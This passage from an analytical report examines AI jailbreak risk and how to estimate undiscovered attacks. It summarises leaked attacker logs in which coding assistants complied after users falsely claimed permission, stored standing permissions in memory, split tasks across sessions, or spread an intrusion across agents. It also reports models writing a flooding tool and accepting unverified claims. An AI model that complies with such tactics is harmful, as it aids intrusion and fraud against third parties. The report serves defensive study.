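Breadth is only one of the four criteria, so a narrow jailbreak could still count as serious if it gave experts a large advantage. The first criterion compares the jailbroken model with tools that are already available, including other AI models. If several companies' models provide the same harmful help, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it adds little, even though the combined risk may be considerable. The score of an unfixed jailbreak would also fall as competing models improved.

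The proposal commits Anthropic to immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to disable power grids. It does not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model, the decision disputed in June.

### Prompt logs recovered from attackers

Red-team results show what skilled people can achieve against a model, but most attackers may work differently. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of files from people who had used AI tools for hacking and fraud. The files included logs of prompts to coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

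In most of the cases described in Cisco Talos' analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The analysis describes no sophisticated jailbreaks or encodings. Some users claimed to own the target system, and others said the work was part of a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. A few stored a general permission in the assistant's memory so that they didn't have to repeat it. Some users also split a project across several sessions or described it in neutral terms.

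These are semantic attacks, and researchers already knew the main kinds: claiming authority and spreading a goal over several messages. Talos does not report how many logs it examined or how often each approach worked, so "most of the time" is the most precise estimate available.

In one log, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and that the messages resembled phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's website. The model accepted this without proof and suggested an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other sources.

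In other cases, the model's resistance had little effect. One user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network and obtained a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after later messages indicated that the user controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, when it had already written the basic tool. Another user got refusals and switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. Some models requested proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission.

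Judging by the logs, a large share of real misuse may come from a few simple families of attack. If so, defenders could prevent much of it without anticipating anything new. However, the attacks worked even though developers had known about these families for years, so knowing about a family is evidently not enough to stop it.

Many people who claim permission really have it. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. If, hypothetically, 95% of users who claim permission were telling the truth, a model that refused them all would turn away 19 legitimate users for every attacker. An honest tester and an attacker can send the same words, so training a model on the wording will not teach it to tell them apart.

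A developer would need information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity. Anthropic applies this principle in its restricted release of Mythos 5, giving approved organisations abilities that it withholds from the public. Monitoring an account over time could also help, as Glukhov and colleagues recommended.

Monitoring would be especially relevant to Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit in the Talos study. It divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents and gave none of them the full objective, so a filter that examines one request at a time would have had little to detect. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

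The logs cannot be treated as a representative sample because they come only from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use better methods. Some users may also have had the permission they claimed, as Talos acknowledges in its discussion of security testing. The study does not give separate results for each model version, so it cannot show whether classifiers like those on Fable 5 would have stopped the same requests. It also does not cover chemical or biological weapons, for which some developers have much stronger safeguards.

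Attackers also have no reason to develop a sophisticated jailbreak while a simple claim works. The logs therefore record which attacks were sufficient, and attackers might switch to different ones if developers blocked those.

A model's compliance did not always lead to successful crime either. In one case, a model wrote and ran a program that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. Talos found that beginners could produce working tools but struggled to improve them, while experienced attackers gained much more. An attack success rate counts compliance with either group as a safeguard failure, although the likely damage differs greatly.

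### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause had delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

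This is compatible with Anthropic's argument in June that a bypass was tolerable if it gave attackers nothing new. A more capable model makes that condition harder to meet, so classifiers can become inadequate even if they work as well as before. Under Amer and colleagues' formula, if a new model doubles the damage from each successful attack, the classifiers have to halve the attacks' success rate to keep the expected damage the same.

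Amodei's explanation gives no required error rate or red-team result for the classifiers, so outsiders cannot tell how far short they fell. As in June, Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, although this time its judgement went against its commercial interests.

Holding a model back protects the public from unanticipated attacks, but only while the pause lasts and only for that company's models. In June, Bruce Schneier estimated that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable 5 and open-source models less than a year behind (Berkman Klein Center, *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, 2026).

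## Estimating undiscovered attacks and what they mean for reliability

Red-team reports and misuse logs contain only the attacks that somebody has found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest, because they miss some species. Their methods can estimate how many species remain unseen and how likely the next observation is to be of a species they haven't yet seen. Defenders could in principle estimate both for attacks, but the likelihood is more useful for judging how far they can rely on a model.

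### How rare finds point to missing ones

A rare species may turn up in a survey once or not at all, so a survey that finds many species only once has probably missed others that are about as rare. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this reasoning from Ronald Fisher's work on missing species to a 1976 study of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his works.

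*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to software to see whether any cause a fault. Each input is like an individual animal, and the behaviour it triggers is its species. A fuzzer concentrates on inputs similar to those that have already produced something new, so its sampling is not random. In tests on six open-source programs, totalling 8.2 months of running time, the estimates nevertheless had fairly little bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer continued.

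*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues that developers deciding whether to release software should ask how likely a user is to meet an undiscovered defect, rather than how many defects remain. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. If testers submit n reports and s of them describe a defect that nobody else reported, then s/n is on average at least as high as the probability that the next user will meet an unknown defect.

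The ratio s/n is an upper limit only on average, so a developer with a single set of reports can use it as an estimate but not as a guaranteed limit. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of individual samples.

### A hypothetical catalogue of jailbreaks

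Suppose a developer has recorded 500 successful attacks and sorted them into 60 families, of which 25 appear once and 10 appear twice. All these figures are invented. The formula s/n, known as the Good–Turing estimate, gives a missing mass of

25 / 500 = 5%.

About one in 20 of the next successful attacks would belong to a family outside the catalogue. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 2% to 8% for this share, called the missing mass. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one that, for a sample of 500, places the missing mass only within about nine percentage points of its average across such samples.

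The ecologist Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of unseen families from f₁, the number seen once, and f₂, the number seen twice:

f₁² / (2 · f₂) = 25² / (2 × 10) ≈ 31.

*Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies this formula to a catalogue of medieval chants and emphasises that the result is a lower bound. The developer should therefore expect at least 91 families in total. If the 31 missing families together account for 5% of successful attacks, each accounts for about 0.16% on average. The catalogue could then lack a third of all families and still cover 95% of successful attacks.

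A second method, called capture–recapture, compares two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 40 families and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the families that exist, there are about 100. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small numbers:

(40 + 1)(30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97.

The teams have found 58 different families between them, so about 39 would remain.

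### Why real attacks would break the assumptions

Attackers do not draw at random from all possible attacks. If the 500 successes came from logs like those that Cisco Talos recovered, in which most users simply claimed to have permission, there might be almost no families that appear only once, and the estimated missing mass would be close to zero. That would be a reasonable forecast for the next week, but not once a developer blocks the simple claims. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that because testers in open-ended red-teaming change what they try as they find new attacks, their results cannot be used to estimate how common failures are without a model of how they chose their attempts.

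Böhme's results suggest that some departure from random sampling is tolerable. But a fuzzer can run millions of inputs and records every one, including those that reveal nothing new. A red team makes far fewer attempts and usually reports only the successes its members find interesting.

Shared sources are a bigger problem for capture–recapture. If both teams had read the same research papers, they might have 24 families in common instead of 12. Chapman's formula would then give a total of about 50. The teams would have found 46 different families between them, so the search would look almost complete even if dozens of unpublished families remained undiscovered.

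Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly shared causes can distort such estimates, using incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. When the estimate used only those two, its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and it was 54 actions too low on average. Adding a different kind of evidence, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, raised the number of runs in which the interval contained the true number to 269. In related tests, the estimates often failed without any warning in the output. Similarly, a developer who wanted two independent searches for jailbreaks would need teams with different sources and methods, and could not confirm their independence from the numbers alone.

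If the teams divide the work, the estimate is too high instead. With only four families in common, the formula gives a total of 253. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one program collected citations by label and another collected them by name. Authors need only one of the two forms, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too high. Differences in difficulty lower the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy families and miss the hard ones.

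The estimates also depend on how analysts divide attacks into families. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes an early study that sorted 78 jailbreak prompts into ten patterns, but another analyst could have chosen five or twenty. Suppose a second analyst of the invented catalogue decides that 15 of the 25 families seen once are variants of large, well-known families. The missing mass falls from 5% to 2%, and Chao's lower bound falls from 31 to 5, although nobody has found or fixed anything. Analysts who sort attacks by their ingredients, as the recombination hypothesis suggests, would probably get lower figures than those who sort by genre.

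Finally, the formulas assume that the population stays the same, but developers keep changing it. *ARES* (2026) reports that repairing a system cut the rate at which red-teaming found vulnerabilities from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures were different in kind and often involved ambiguous requests, so a catalogue from before the repair would have been a poor guide to them. Patches can also raise the missing mass. Suppose that known families account for 95% of successes, and that patches stop the families responsible for 90% of all successes. The system would be much safer, but half of the remaining successes would come from families outside the catalogue.

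Software research has not settled whether searching for flaws eventually exhausts them. According to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), one study of mature software found no clear decline in new vulnerabilities, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Language models change faster than most mature software, and each new model may add weaknesses as well as remove them.

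Published estimates of the number or probability of undiscovered jailbreak families are hard to find and may not exist. *CoFiBreak* (2026) probably comes closest. It plots the number of distinct strategies an automated attacker finds as its search continues. Ecologists use the same kind of curve for species, and a flattening curve suggests that the search is running out of new strategies or species. But *CoFiBreak*'s curve covers only one attacker's repertoire, not all possible attacks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to situations missing from a machine-learning system's data, with sensors as its example. Theodoro cites a preprint that uses capture–recapture to judge whether language models have found all the flaws in a web application.

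A credible estimate of undiscovered jailbreaks would need a stable model, rules set in advance for sorting jailbreaks into families, and a record of repeated finds as well as new ones. FAR.AI's test of 1,000 random combinations was close to random sampling, but it used a list of 67 known techniques, so it could not show how many techniques the list was missing.

### From the number of attacks to the chance of a find

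Even a correct count would not tell a developer how reliable the model is, because some attacks are much harder to find than others. Suppose that attackers find attack i at an average rate of rᵢ per hour of effort, independently of the other attacks. The chance that they miss it for T hours is exp(−rᵢT). Multiplying these chances for all the attacks and subtracting the result from one gives the chance of at least one find:

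1 − exp(−T · Σ rᵢ).

The chance that attackers find an undiscovered attack in a given number of hours depends only on the sum of the attacks' discovery rates. A thousand attacks that each take a million hours to find on average have a combined rate of one per 1,000 hours. A single attack that takes 100 hours to find on average has a rate ten times as high. In 100 hours, attackers would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the thousand and a 63% chance of finding the single easier one.

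Fixing the easy attack removes all the risk it contributes, while fixing one of the thousand hard attacks removes only a thousandth of theirs. A large number of hard attacks therefore poses a small risk per hour of searching, but developers can reduce it only slowly by fixing attacks one at a time. The total risk can still become large if enough people try. If 10,000 people each searched for an hour, at least one of them would almost certainly find one of the thousand, and could then share it with everyone else, who would not need to search.

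Risk adds up in the same way over repeated requests. If a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. Independence is a strong assumption, because models with the same average refusal rate can behave differently. One model might have a 0.1% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, while another might always answer one request in 1,000 and never answer the rest. An attacker who asks one particular question 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer from the first model, but only a 0.1% chance from the second.

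### Repeated attempts and rare answers

Real models fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 159 harmful requests to study how success grows with repeated attempts. They assumed that each request has its own probability of success and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that attackers have broken is then approximately

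1 − C · N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so progress is slow. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. An attacker who had broken 70% of requests in 100 tries each would have broken about 88% after 1,000.

The team tested three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, with two automated judges. Its method, SABER, used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and was wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. It was wrong by 12.0 points.

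Two of the three attacks alter characters or add optimised strings, so they are not semantic. The third rewrites the request in ordinary language, and the predictions for it were within 2.3 points in every test. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on between 93% and nearly 100% of requests. Some of these successes may be errors by the judges, which also accumulate over 1,000 tries.

The results also show that ranking attacks by single attempts can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one after 15 tries. A developer who defended only against the attack that succeeded more often on the first try might leave the more dangerous one in place.

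Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that a small test would miss altogether. The team, mostly from Anthropic, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful output, even when the model nearly always refused it. They then looked at the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test. If Q(n) is the probability of harm that only one prompt in n exceeds, they found that

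−ln(−ln Q(n))

rises in roughly a straight line as ln n increases. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to certify that there is none, because a forecast of 0.1% could mean 1%. Their forecasts of the risk from the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time.

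SABER, by Feng and colleagues, and Anthropic's forecasts, by Jones and colleagues, partly solve the problem of undiscovered attacks. Both can predict that an unusual wording from a known source will eventually work, before anyone has seen it work. But Feng and colleagues repeat known attack methods, and Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in the small test and in later use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts with a language model and did not let it adapt to the target. Neither method can forecast a family of attacks that the source never produces.

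### What an unsuccessful search allows

If attackers find weaknesses at a constant rate r, the chance of finding none in n hours is exp(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A search of n hours without a find therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about

3 / n finds per hour.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. This puts an upper limit of about one per 580 hours on the rate of discovery. The true rate may be far lower, but at the upper limit, another 1,000 hours of the same effort would have an 82% chance of producing a universal jailbreak.

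*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out which conclusions a clean result supports when a test counts prompts instead of hours. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts will miss it less than 5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts will miss it 59% of the time, and the tester needs about 3,000 prompts to bring this below 5%. For a rate of one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

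The limits are too optimistic when prompts resemble one another. If a test contains groups of m similar prompts, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153. This matters a great deal for semantic attacks, because variants of one family tend to succeed or fail together. A thousand wordings from 20 families provide good evidence about those 20 families and very little about a twenty-first.

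Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. By this reasoning, the limit of one find per 580 hours is also too optimistic, because hours of work by the same person are not independent. The rate may also fall if participants try their best ideas first, or rise as they learn about the system, which apparently happened in Anthropic's public challenge.

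One good campaign can still be very informative. Suppose it would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe model 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign would break both kinds of model equally often, its failure provides no evidence. Developers could estimate how often the campaign breaks unsafe models by having the same red team attack a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result.

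### How the rate changes with effort and ability

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how attackers' success grows as they try more strategies. They tested AI agents with tools on 176 prompts for harmful tasks, using up to ten multi-turn strategies per prompt. Their discovery curve shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the first s strategies worked. Within ten strategies, the attacks succeeded on 26% to 32% of prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% to 87% with Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the prompts named the tools.

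Returns diminished quickly. Doubling the limit from five strategies to ten raised the average score for completing harmful tasks by only three to five points out of 100 for each of the five models. The remaining tasks may have been well protected, or the one language model that wrote all the strategies may have been producing fewer new ones. The curve would flatten in either case, so only tests with a different kind of attacker could distinguish the two explanations.

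In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's ability. They removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using methods that people also use, such as role-play and persuasion. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Against a particular target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

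Panfilov and colleagues infer that people will become less effective at red-teaming as models improve. Their forecast assigns human attackers a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which is a very rough stand-in for skill at deception. People can also use the latest models in their attacks, and AISI was still breaking the best-protected systems in 2026. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, which fits AISI's view that resistance depends more on a developer's investment than on capability.

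The results for attackers are more worrying for models already in use. Even if a deployed model stays the same, the rates rᵢ rise once anyone can download a better attacker, so an upper limit that a red team established at launch may no longer hold a year later.

### Time to find an attack and time to repair it

A developer who cannot show that no attacks exist can still argue that they are rare and that repairs will come quickly enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out such an argument in detail. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptably low risk in a particular setting. The paper's hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant will not help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper assumes that these novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000,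 and that they need at least two weeks for a serious attempt.

The argument begins with a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many hours each member spends on evading the safeguards as the number of answers grows. Experts then estimate a, the number of misuse attempts per year, and D, the damage from a successful one. They also estimate p(t), the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. The expected damage per year is

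a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt.

Safeguards reduce the damage by adding time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project would take 60 days with an unrestricted model and that evading the safeguards adds another 40. If half of all attackers would persist for 60 days but only a fifth would persist for 100, the safeguards prevent 60% of the projects that would otherwise have reached that stage, even though every attacker could eventually have found a way through. The case therefore needs an estimate of how much time evasion adds, rather than a count of undiscovered attacks.

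Someone may find a universal jailbreak after release and share it, which would remove the extra time for everyone. The developer keeps the red team searching, pays for reports of jailbreaks and promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit. If a repair is impossible, the developer restricts access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need time to complete a project even with full help from the model.

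The share of time a system is vulnerable depends on how long attackers take to find an attack and how long the developer takes to fix it. If attackers need six months on average to find a new universal jailbreak, and the developer needs one month to notice and fix it, the system is vulnerable for one month in seven, or about 14% of the time. If noticing and fixing it takes a day, the share falls to about 0.5%. Cutting the repair time from a month to a day helps about as much as making attacks take 30 times longer to find.

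Noticing the attack is probably the weakest part of the argument. In the simulation, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month begins when it sees the risk rising, so it has about two months to notice. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* includes one estimate that, in ordinary software, attacks using a previously unknown flaw last 312 days on average before anyone discloses the flaw. Other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. A developer that hosts its own model has an advantage over software vendors because it can monitor every conversation, but a fluent request that looks harmless may not attract attention. The argument is also limited to novices, who are more likely to depend on jailbreaks that others have made public. It would be much weaker against an experienced group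 that found its own jailbreak and kept it secret.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that a new jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt misuse, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak becomes widely known. A developer can choose pessimistic figures to allow for this, but some risk will remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in other safety-critical industries, developers must document the remaining risk, and a specific person or body must decide whether to accept it or pay to reduce it further.

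Like fast repair in general, the argument works least well when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave these cases open. The developer would have to show that attackers are very unlikely to find a jailbreak in the first place. Unsuccessful searches could show this, but a red team would have to search for about 30,000 hours without finding a jailbreak to establish with 95% confidence that it finds fewer than one per 10,000 hours.
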